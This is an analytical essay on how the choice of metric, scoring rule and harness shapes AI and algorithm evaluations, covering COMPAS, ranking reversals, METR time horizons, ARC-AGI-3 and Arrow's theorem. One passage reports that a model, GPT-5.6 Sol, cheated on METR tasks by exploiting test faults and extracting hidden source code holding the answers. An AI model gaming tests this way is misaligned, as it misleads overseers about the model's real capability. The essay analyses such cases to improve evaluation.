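A researcher can report accuracy without believing the assumptions behind it. Hutchinson and colleagues distinguish evaluations that compare learning methods from evaluations that help someone decide whether to use a system. Accuracy can be reasonable for comparing methods, but its assumptions become ethical commitments when a hospital or an employer relies on the same figure to decide whether to use a system.

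More careful evaluators usually drop some of the assumptions and keep others. A decision theorist, for example, rejects the idea that all failures are equivalent but still judges the system by its results and measures all failures on one scale. Hutchinson and colleagues quote a paper on fairness that defines a variable as "the cost of detention in units of crime prevented". Someone who thinks that detaining an innocent person violates a right will object to that unit, whatever value the variable takes. Hutchinson and colleagues concede that evaluators may not always be able to avoid these assumptions, and ask them to acknowledge and examine the ones that remain.

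### The dispute over COMPAS

US courts have used COMPAS, a program then sold by Northpointe, to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among those with no new charges, 44.9% of Black defendants had received a medium or high risk score, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black people.

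Northpointe replied that its scores meant roughly the same for both groups. Among defendants with a medium or high score, about 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both sides had calculated their figures correctly from the same records. ProPublica compared false-positive rates (FPR), the share of people who do not reoffend who are flagged. Northpointe compared positive predictive values (PPV), also called precision, the share of flagged people who do reoffend.

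In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that connects the two:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend, and FNR is the false-negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the program does not flag. The identity follows from counting people. In a group of *N*, the program correctly flags *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR) people. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the number wrongly flagged. Dividing that by *N* × (1 − *p*), the number who do not reoffend, gives the false-positive rate.

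Suppose a program has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 for each of two groups of 1,000 people, but 50% of the first group reoffend and only 30% of the second.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 233 | 140 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 47% | 20% |

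A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the program misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet people in the first group who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged. No programmer can remove this gap while keeping the other two rates equal, unless the base rates are the same or the program never flags anyone wrongly. In Broward County, about 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended by ProPublica's measure. This difference explains much of the gap in false-positive rates, but not all, since COMPAS also missed a larger share of white reoffenders.

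A court mathematically cannot have all three equalities, but mathematics does not determine which one it should give up. The court could reduce the first group's false-positive rate to 20% by randomly ignoring four in seven of that group's flags. PPV would stay at 0.6, but the court would miss 350 of the group's 500 reoffenders instead of 150. Alternatively, a better program might wrongly flag only 100 people in the first group while still catching 350 reoffenders. The false-positive and false-negative rates would then match those of the second group, but a flag would be right 78% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second.

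Different rates matter most to different people. A defendant who will not reoffend wants a low false-positive rate, a judge wants to know how far to trust a flag, and a future victim wants the program to miss as few reoffenders as possible. Which rate matters most also depends on what the flag is used for. If it leads to jail, a false positive may lock up someone who would not have reoffended for months. If it leads to drug treatment, the people the program fails to flag lose out.

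A decision theorist could propose giving false positives and false negatives the same relative weight for everyone, applying one cut-off and accepting the resulting false-positive rates. If the risk estimates are accurate, this minimises the weighted total of errors. But it requires the moral premise that only the total matters, regardless of how the errors are divided between the groups. The base rates are also disputable, because the records show charges rather than crimes. If the police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, part of the difference in *p* comes from policing, and anyone who uses charges as the label treats that part as a difference in behaviour.

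### How numbers let people disown a choice

A judge who detains a defendant because of a high score can say that the program rated the defendant a danger. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials turn to numbers when their authority is weak, because a calculation lets them decide without seeming to. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which planned dams and flood defences, developed its cost-benefit analysis while power companies and rival agencies were challenging its projects. French state engineers enjoyed more trust and could rely more openly on their own judgement.

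The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases where sincere people or institutions with subtle values adopt a simplified version of those values, often a number, and let it dominate their decisions. A student goes to university out of curiosity and ends up caring mainly about grades. A company that wanted a safe chatbot could similarly come to care about the chatbot's refusal rate, and its staff might not notice that they had changed their goal.

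Branford and Kraft are more concerned with people who had no part in choosing the metric. In AI benchmarking, they find four of the five "faces" of oppression that the political philosopher Iris Marion Young identified: exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness and cultural imperialism. Powerlessness means taking part in an activity without authority over its terms. Members of the public rely on benchmark results that they cannot audit, and low-paid annotators apply labelling rules that their clients wrote. Cultural imperialism occurs when one group's outlook becomes the standard for everyone. Branford and Kraft cite an analysis of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which had disproportionately many questions about men and Western places.

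Their example of a company with influence over its own test is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for the set, and the two organisations kept this quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model, which it promoted with its FrontierMath results. According to Branford and Kraft, OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Other people had to trust the results without knowing about the relationship, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise.

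Branford and Kraft call the harm an avoidable structural injustice, without claiming that anyone designed the system to cause it, because it comes from many ordinary decisions but powerful companies could reduce it and have not. Their case is strongest for annotators and for speakers of languages that few benchmarks cover. It is less convincing for researchers who feel compelled to chase leaderboards. Branford and Kraft admit that these researchers are skilled professionals, whom Young's account would normally exclude from the powerless, and a slower career is a much milder harm than most of the harms Young had in mind.

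### What value-laden scores can still establish

Although values affect what an evaluator measures, scores are not arbitrary, because the system's behaviour determines the result. Once the label and the cut-off for COMPAS are fixed, a supporter and an opponent of the program will get the same false-positive rate from the same records. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li themselves leave room for neutrality. They think ethical values should help to settle the tasks, the standards of validity and the response to path dependence, after which only epistemic values should decide what the results show.

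*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* describes two rules that philosophers have proposed for limiting the role of values in science. Heather Douglas allows values to affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but not to serve as a direct reason for accepting or rejecting a claim. Elizabeth Anderson allows them as long as they do not "drive inquiry to a predetermined conclusion". A company that tried ten metrics and published the one on which its product came first would break Anderson's rule, while a hospital that chose recall in advance because it fears missing cancers would not.

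Epistemic standards can also rule out a metric regardless of anyone's values. For example, a model's test score is poor evidence of its ability if the model has memorised the answers. Sterkenburg maintains that engineers have real epistemic reasons for many of their design choices, even though value judgements inevitably enter when they apply those reasons. A critic who treats every technical reason as really political will miss that some metrics are better evidence than others.

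Numbers can also restrain favouritism, as Porter's own history illustrates. A rule that a dam's benefits must exceed its costs gave engineers grounds for refusing a politician's pet project. Exam marks make it harder for a teacher to promote the children of friends. COMPAS also left records that outsiders could analyse. ProPublica could not have calculated a false-positive rate for judges' private hunches, which may have been better or worse. Demanding that the ethical choices in metrics be defended is therefore compatible with measuring a great deal, and sometimes depends on it.

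### Who should choose the metric

One way to judge a metric is against a list of approved values, such as fairness or transparency. But people in a diverse society rank these values differently, and even those who agree on fairness may disagree about how to measure it, as they did over COMPAS. Many engineers would instead allow any value that does not reduce performance, but this assumes someone has already chosen a performance metric.

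*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* proposes first asking whether a system is adequate for its purpose, given its users, methods and setting. One example is an academic recruitment tool that scores the mood of applicants' CVs. It rates "I am a highly motivated individual" as positive and "I am interested in a software development role" as neutral. Mood is a poor basis for choosing an academic, even if the tool detects it accurately. The proposal helps identify such mismatches, but it is less helpful when people disagree about the purpose. For example, someone has to decide what a risk score should do when a prosecutor and a defence lawyer want different things from it, as they may.

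Branford and Kraft draw on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who imagines science guided by the best available approximation to a conversation that includes every human point of view. Existing attempts at participation fall well short of this ideal. In public red-teaming, volunteers try to make a model misbehave, and LMArena relies on its visitors' votes. Branford and Kraft relay the criticism that companies advertise these exercises as democratic while using the unpaid work to improve their products. Participants also cannot dispute the terms of the evaluation. A visitor to LMArena can prefer one answer to another but cannot vote to give accuracy more weight than charm. Respondents to the Moral Machine, which collected tens of millions of decisions, could not vote to exclude social status from the comparison.

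Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, went further by inviting about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic then trained a model on the result. The model showed less bias on BBQ than one trained on the company's own rules, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. This shows that public input can shape a working system without an obvious loss of ability. But the participants had no say in how to measure the outcome. Researchers chose BBQ as the test of bias, although a better score on it may only reflect better reasoning.

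Under a better procedure for a program like COMPAS, a legislature would hear from defendants and victims, then state which error rates the courts should equalise and why. Defence lawyers could challenge the choice, and statisticians would then check whether the program met the standard. Branford and Kraft want regulators to create venues for this kind of argument, with evaluations that are specific to one use and repeated over time.

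This will be much harder for a general-purpose chatbot, which affects people in many countries and may be out of date before a public hearing ends. Developers can at least publicly explain their choices, as "Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM) does. Outsiders can then object to a particular choice, though the developer can still ignore them.

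## How far results depend on the metric and the scoring rules

Who chose a metric, and why, would hardly matter if every sensible metric ranked AI systems in the same order. The ranking of detectors A and B reverses when the metric changes, but their numbers are invented, so tests of real systems are better evidence. In some of these tests, researchers rescored the same stored answers with another metric. In others, they changed what counted as a success or how often a system had to succeed, or they ran the same model in a different harness (the software, tools and settings around a model during a test).

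### The same answers under another metric

Re-scoring stored answers gives the cleanest evidence, because only the scoring can then change the ranking. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) did this in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, an audit with some preregistered predictions. They studied five evaluator choices: the scoring function, the version of the answer key, the threshold for accepting an answer, the output format and the language of the prompt. Re-scoring can test only the first three, because a new format or language requires new answers.

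The main test case is a reading task in which a program lists the relations between people, places and organisations in a document, such as who was born where. Some relations appear within one sentence, and others only emerge from several sentences together. Researchers often report the gap between a program's scores on the two kinds, and treat a small gap as a sign that the program can connect sentences. On 498 documents, one method's gap was 0.031 larger than its rival's under the original answer key, but 0.005 smaller under a revised key that other researchers later published because the original left out true relations.

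Lu and colleagues call this a reversal, but the margin of error around the second figure includes zero, so it is safer to say that a clear difference became a tie. They also call the finding exploratory, and they had to retrain both methods because the released versions scored well below the published results.

Rankings flipped 13 times across the audit. Ten of the flips came from replacing a fixed threshold with one set when the program's output was decoded. Three came from the answer key, and only the one described above involved a shift larger than chance would explain. None came from the scoring function. A decision theorist would expect the threshold to matter, because it determines how a program trades misses against false alarms.

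Bisht and Agarwal (2026) report a more dramatic case in *The Metric Picks the Winner*. They worked on a contest to predict how a drug that a program has never seen will change the activity of 12,995 genes in a human cell. The score for each drug is a weighted sum of squared errors,

Σ *w* × (predicted activity − measured activity)²

where lower is better and the weights *w* add up to 1. The official weights emphasise the genes that the particular drug affects most. Before Bisht and Agarwal had those weights, they used a substitute that gave more weight to genes whose activity varies little.

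| Model | Error with substitute weights (rank) | Error with official weights (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network, chemistry only | 0.1113 (2) | 0.4977 (1) |
| Deep network with retrieval | 0.1123 (3) | 0.5008 (2) |
| Retrieval from similar drugs | 0.1166 (6) | 0.5105 (3) |
| Linear model, chemical descriptors | 0.1128 (4) | 0.5109 (4) |
| Linear model, structural fingerprints | 0.1100 (1) | 0.5126 (5) |
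| Average response to all training drugs | 0.1155 (5) | 0.5390 (6) |

With the substitute weights, a simple linear model came first, and Bisht and Agarwal initially concluded that deep networks added nothing. The linear model fell to fifth with the official weights. It trailed the deep network with retrieval by 0.012 (95% interval 0.010 to 0.014, over 5,611 drugs), so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

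Bisht and Agarwal overstate the change when they write that the ranking flips "almost end to end". Nine of the 15 pairs of models keep their order, and all six reversals involve either the linear fingerprint model or the retrieval model. The deep networks also went through only two rounds of testing with the official weights, against five with the substitute. The official weights fit the purpose better, because people who search for drugs want to know what each drug does to a cell. The study is therefore stronger evidence against using convenient substitutes than it is for a conflict between experts' preferred metrics.

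Academics and companies prefer different metrics for programs that predict how much a treatment, such as a drug or a discount, would change the outcome for a particular person. Nobody can observe the true effect, because each person either receives the treatment or doesn't. Academics therefore use partly simulated data, in which a formula supplies the outcomes with and without treatment, and measure the error in each person's predicted effect. Companies use real data, and may measure the effect among the 20% of people whom the program ranked highest.

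*Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026) compared 19 methods. The method with the lowest individual error ranked 13th on average by the top-20% metric, even though both scores came from the same simulated data. A company that chose its method from the academic literature could therefore end up with one that is poor at picking customers for a discount.

Over whole rankings, the two kinds of metric had an average Kendall's tau of 0.256, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, so they ordered about 63% of pairs the same way. Agreement among the companies' own ranking metrics was only 0.355, or about 68% of pairs. The two communities' metrics therefore disagreed with each other only slightly more than the companies' metrics did among themselves. Of the 111 datasets in this comparison, 100 were versions of one simulation with 747 people. Rankings from samples of that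 size are unstable, so chance probably explains part of the disagreement.

Some ranking reversals come from faults in the evaluation. In *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026) tested eight programs that predict how a cell responds when researchers turn down one of its genes. They varied how many of the most affected genes counted towards the score. Raising that number from 50 to 4,000 changed which program scored best in 86.7% of evaluations under precision, but in at most 33.3% under any of three other metrics.

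They traced part of this difference to a standard practice in evaluation software. Many of the programs predict a single response, which the software copies until there are as many rows as real cells. A statistical test then treats the copies as independent evidence. With 100 copies and 100 comparison cells, the test statistic grows by a factor of about 7.6, although the copies contain no new information. Long lists of barely affected genes therefore pass as significant, and precision is the metric they affect most. Much of the problem is thus a mistake that programmers can fix, although someone who saw only the 86.7% might think that the choice of gene count reflects a deep disagreement about biology.

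### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Changing the metric can also change how progress appears. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which larger language models had and smaller ones lacked. On some tests, scores stayed near chance as models grew, then rose sharply. This worried forecasters, because a dangerous ability might appear with as little warning.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that all-or-nothing metrics created many of these jumps. Suppose an arithmetic problem has a ten-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, the model succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰.

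| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a long answer counts only if every digit is right, a model whose accuracy on single digits rises from 50% to 70% seems to have barely improved, while one that rises from 80% to 95% seems to have made a breakthrough. Small tests also hide early progress, because a model that solves one problem in a thousand will usually score zero on a hundred problems. When Schaeffer and his colleagues re-scored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by how many corrections each needed, the improvement became gradual. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two metrics, exact match and all-or-nothing marking of multiple-choice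 questions.

Wei answered that people often want an exact match. For example, a bank balance with one wrong digit is of little use to a customer. Others questioned whether metrics explain every jump. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell below a certain level. They found the same pattern with metrics that give partial credit. That year, Schaeffer and others wrote that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on how much probability a model gives to the specific wrong answers offered, as well as to the right one.

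The dispute has narrowed. Arithmetic shows that exact-match scoring can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump, but Du's results suggest that it doesn't account for every jump. The choice of metric still depends on who will use the results. A forecaster needs partial credit because it can reveal an ability before it becomes useful, while a bank about to install a system needs to know how often the whole answer is right.

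### How often a system has to succeed

The same question arises in one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, that the model is predicted to complete with a given reliability. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, evaluators first estimate how long skilled people take over each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. They run the model on the tasks and fit a curve for how its success rate declines as tasks get longer. The curve has the form

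probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* determines how steeply success falls. A reader can then find the length of task at which the curve crosses 50%, 80% or any other level. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and says nothing about how long the model can work alone.

On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% shortens the horizon by a factor of nearly 11.

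The figure to use depends on what happens after a failure. If a programmer can check the model's attempt at a two-hour job in ten minutes, 50% reliability is plenty, because each check has an even chance of saving her two hours. If nobody can check the result, and the loss from an error is four times the gain from a success, the model breaks even at 80%. If the loss is 49 times the gain, it breaks even at 98%. METR (2026) warned in a January note on the method's limits that some critical tasks need a success rate of at least 98%, and that a horizon of several hours at 50% doesn't mean people can hand over every shorter task.

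The two levels can also rank models differently. METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, well behind Opus 4.5, but an 80% horizon of 32 minutes, five minutes ahead. This reversal is weak evidence that it was the more reliable model, because five minutes is tiny compared with the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 at the 50% level, which ran from under two hours to more than 20. METR also points out that both horizons come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers. Improvement on very long tasks can flatten the curve and so lower a model's 80% horizon, even if the model does no worse on short tasks.

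Estimating horizons at higher levels of reliability means extrapolating further beyond the data. The curve that fits both figures for Opus 4.5 would put its 99% horizon at about seven seconds, but that number isn't trustworthy. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths, with well under 1% of them faulty. Hospitals and banks often need that kind of reliability, and the published horizons don't show how long a task a model can complete that reliably.

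### When a success comes from cheating

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, in June and found more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of doing the task. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

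| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR does not regard any of these results as a robust measurement. Its tasks support estimates only up to about 16 hours, and The Decoder notes that just five of the 228 tasks are that long. More data would narrow the intervals but would not determine which rule to use. A manager who wants to know how much honest work the model will do should count cheating as failure. That rule may underestimate what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of the tasks properly if it had tried. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so this rule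 is less neutral than it seems. Counting cheating as success overstates the model's skill at software engineering, though a security team might care a great deal that the model can find and exploit hidden weaknesses.

METR still assessed the model's danger, judging that it was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend, so it did not have to choose one of the three figures. This is a good way to handle a result that depends so heavily on the scoring rule.

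Even without cheating, the rule for success can be too generous. In March, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of software projects in SWE-bench Verified to review repairs that had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The review covered three of the 12 projects and 95 of the 500 problems, and METR reported that many of the repairs would not be accepted into the real software. Passing the tests is a reasonable standard for an evaluator who needs thousands of quick verdicts, but a maintainer also has to maintain the code afterwards.

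METR has since added tasks that no program can mark. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), covers capabilities that matter for automating AI research. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Both the tasks and the scoring rules differ from the earlier ones, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference in results. But the results show that a ranking based on automatically marked work may be a poor guide to work that requires judgement.

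### The same model in a different harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Scores depend on how many actions a model needs compared with a human baseline, so a player who finishes a game can still lose marks for using too many. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public ones.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for all developers and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI-designed features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

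| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap between the two harnesses is large at every setting. Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

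OpenAI had argued for such a change before Astra's release. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, OpenAI (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the model could keep its reasoning and condense its history. The official harness discarded the reasoning after every move and eventually dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI objected that customers don't use its models this way. It has an interest in the higher score, but the objection is fair if the aim is to measure what a customer can expect.

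ARC Prize defends the Standard harness for a different purpose. A shared, minimal harness allows like-for-like comparison between companies, and ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now publishes both results with labels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* shows why the labels matter. Many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, Astra's lead is 55 points instead of 92. Astra is well ahead either way, but the mixed comparison exaggerated the improvement.

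Harnesses affect ordinary programming tests too. An Epoch AI newsletter, which gives its authors' own views, reports that changing the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Changing the prompt and sampling settings on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, produced scores from 74% to 80%. Those differences were not statistically significant, and a score near 77% on a test of that size has a standard error of about three points.

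These findings show that scores change, but not that rankings do. If a better harness adds ten points to every model's score, the order stays the same. If it adds 15 points to one model and five to the model ranked above it, a lead of less than ten points reverses. The newsletter says that harnesses make the largest difference to weaker models, so a good one may narrow the gaps between models and make their order depend more on chance. The newsletter recommends a standard harness for comparing models and a leading commercial product for finding out what the best models can do.

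### Rankings that survive

Many rankings stay the same when the metric changes. In the gene study, the winner stayed the same in at least two-thirds of evaluations under each of the three metrics other than precision. In the drug study, the two deep networks kept their order relative to each other and to the average response. In the treatment study, all three metrics based on simulated outcomes ranked the same method first on one dataset. The ImageNet results show that rankings can also hold on new test data.

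Some changes to the metric or the answer key cannot alter a ranking of models. Lu and colleagues prove that renaming the labels in an answer key leaves accuracy and the usual forms of F1 unchanged, provided the evaluator renames the models' answers in the same way. Reporting error instead of accuracy also preserves the ranking, as does taking the square root of each model's average squared error.

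Broad conclusions tend to be less sensitive to the choice of metric or scoring rules than claims about which model is best. *OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares programs that analyse health data from the phones and watches of 11,894 people, and checks how sensitive its results are to several choices, including the metric for yes-or-no predictions. It concludes overall that large pre-trained models perform strongly, but well-tuned older methods remain highly competitive. That conclusion would still hold if the top few programs changed places slightly, but a claim that one of them is the best for health data might not.

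### Telling harmless differences from real disagreements

A reversal reflects a difference in values only if it would persist with unlimited test data and every fault corrected. The five-minute lead of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 80% might well disappear under those conditions, and so might much of the instability in the gene study. The revised answer key in the reading task also corrected mistakes, so users have good reason to prefer it whatever their values.

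Other reversals in ranking would remain. If two programs forecast a hospital's daily admissions for four days, the first might be exactly right three times and wrong by 40 patients once, while the second is wrong by 15 every day. The first has the smaller average error (10 patients against 15), but the second has the smaller average squared error (225 against 400). More data of the same kind would confirm both results. A hospital that can absorb an extra 15 patients but not 40 should choose the second program, while one that pays temporary staff for each patient it failed to predict should choose the first.

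How to treat cheating, whether to use 50% or 80%, and which harness to choose all depend mostly on what people want from the score. Evaluators can reduce confusion by stating what their metric is meant to measure, as ARC Prize does with its two harnesses.

Lu and colleagues propose declaring a tie when defensible scoring choices disagree about which system is better. This covered all 14 reversals caused by scoring choices on two sets of translation results, but only 3 of 13 on the reading task. Using human ratings as the reference, they also found that 66% of the declared ties were false for German to English and 88% for Chinese to English. A tie is sensible when nobody knows what the system will be used for, but a hospital that knows whether it is more concerned about one large error or many small ones would ignore useful information by accepting a tie.

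### What would show how common reversals are

None of these studies shows how often changing the metric reverses a ranking in general. Researchers tend to write papers about reversals when they find them, and a paper reporting that five metrics agreed would attract less notice. Lu and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, which helps, but they concentrated on a field where several official answer keys exist and reversals are easier to find. Checking whether any pair of systems changes places is not informative either, because nineteen methods form 171 pairs and at least one pair is almost certain to change order.

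A convincing study would start from a random sample of benchmarks used to make decisions. Before anyone saw the results, each benchmark's intended users would list the metrics they consider defensible. The researchers would then re-score stored answers and report the share of model pairs that change order, counting only pairs whose difference is larger than chance would explain under both metrics. They would report separately how often the winner changes, since a buyer usually cares more about first place than about ninth. If the winner changed on 20% of benchmarks, a sample of 100 would estimate that share to within about eight percentage points.

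Most of this would be cheap if evaluators published models' answers to individual test items. Testing a new harness would still be expensive, because it requires new answers. ARC Prize's 12 runs of one model, Astra, on one benchmark cost about $359,000, covering two harnesses at six levels of effort.

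## Whether many scores can be combined into one ranking

When a ranking depends on the metric, people often combine several scores into one aggregate score and call the model with the highest one the best overall. Ranking detector C first requires no rule for combining scores, because it did at least as well as A and B on every count. But when two models each lead on a different metric, whoever ranks them has to decide how much of a gain on one metric makes up for a loss on another.

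The weights in a weighted average determine how much a gain on one metric offsets a loss on another. If accuracy has a weight of 3 and speed a weight of 1, both on a scale from 0 to 100, a model can make up for losing one point of accuracy by gaining three points of speed. Someone who hardly cares about speed will reject that rate of exchange. Some evaluators therefore prefer rules that seem not to need one, such as counting the metrics on which each model wins.

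### A ranking that goes round in a circle

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) shows how counting wins can fail, using HELM's results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. Three models had the following results on the formal logic exam. Lower numbers are better for time and length.

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Output length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
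| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

If each metric counts as one vote, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Every model loses to one of the others by two votes to one, so none can come first. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet described the same cycle among voters. Counting votes also ignores the size of each lead, so GPT-4's 25-point lead over GPT-3.5 in accuracy counts as much as GPT-3.5's 0.08-second lead in time.

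Gordienko and colleagues looked for cycles and found them in 51 of the 57 subjects. More than 20 models form over a thousand trios, so this shows that cycles are easy to find but not that a typical trio has one.

### The model that changes other models' places

Averaging each model's ranks across tasks always produces an order, but adding a third model can reverse the order of the first two. Suppose model X beats model Y on three of five tasks and loses to it on the other two. X has the better average rank, 1.4 to Y's 1.6. Then somebody enters model Z, which comes last on the three tasks X won and second on the other two, behind Y and ahead of X. X's average rank becomes 1.8 and Y's stays at 1.6, so Y now ranks above X even though neither model's scores have changed.

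| | Without Z | With Z |
|---|---|---|
| Order on tasks 1 to 3 | X, Y | X, Y, Z |
| Order on tasks 4 and 5 | Y, X | Y, Z, X |
| Average rank of X | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Average rank of Y | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Adding Z moves Y into first place ahead of X, the previous leader, although neither X nor Y has changed. The company that makes Y could therefore take the lead by entering Z as well.

The same thing happens with real models. On the world history exam, Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, and Claude 3 Opus came third, ahead of GPT-3.5. They then added a version of Llama 2 that was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. They found such flips in 44 subjects. Many leaderboards use a "mean win rate", which gives the same order as average rank and so has the same fault.

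The scores would show how wide Y's lead over X is on the two tasks where Z finished between them. A defender of average rank could say that Z's position is somewhat relevant because it may indicate a wide lead, but Z could also have finished between them if the lead were very narrow.

### What Arrow proved

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that such faults are unavoidable for any rule that works only from rankings. In terms of benchmarks, if there are at least three models and two metrics, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

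1. The rule accepts any combination of rankings.
2. It produces a complete and consistent order, so that if X is above Y and Y is above Z, X is above Z.
3. If every metric puts X above Y, the overall order does too.
4. The overall order of X and Y depends only on how each metric orders those two models.
5. No single metric settles every comparison.

Majority voting breaks the second condition and average rank breaks the fourth. A leaderboard sorted by accuracy alone breaks the fifth.

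Arrow was writing about people, and not all his conditions matter as much for metrics. A dictator wrongs the citizens whose preferences he ignores, but a metric can't be wronged, so that objection doesn't apply to a bank that ignores output length because it cares only about accuracy. Metrics have no claim to equal votes either. The HELM results that Gordienko and colleagues used include four measures of accuracy and two of efficiency, so with equal votes, accuracy would have most of them because of which metrics someone chose to include.

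The theorem also does not cover rules that use the scores themselves. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) distinguishes ordinal benchmarks, which combine rankings, from cardinal ones, which combine scores. Suppose X leads Y by one point on each of three tasks, and Y leads X by 20 points on each of the other two. Y's average is 7.4 points higher, and adding Z changes neither average.

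Combining scores into one ranking works only if a point means the same on every task. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that using scores does not avoid Arrow's impossibility result unless the scales can be compared. Two percentages may look comparable when they are not. If model X scores 70 and 50 on two tests and model Y scores 65 and 54, X has the higher average, 60 against 59.5. Suppose the second test offers four answers per question, and the evaluator corrects for guessing so that 25% becomes 0 and 100% stays the same. The second scores become 33.3 and 38.7, and Y leads by 51.8 to 51.7. The correction is reasonable and leaves the order on each test unchanged, but it reverses the overall ranking.

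The choice of average can also affect the ranking. Schuetz and colleagues, who compared programs for health data, divide each program's error by a reference program's and take the geometric mean of these ratios. If a program halves the error on one task and doubles it on another, the geometric mean is 1, so the two changes cancel out. The ordinary average would be 1.25, which makes the program look worse than the reference. For a patient who relies on the second task, the improvement on the first may not make up for the doubled error.

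### More varied tasks, less stable rankings

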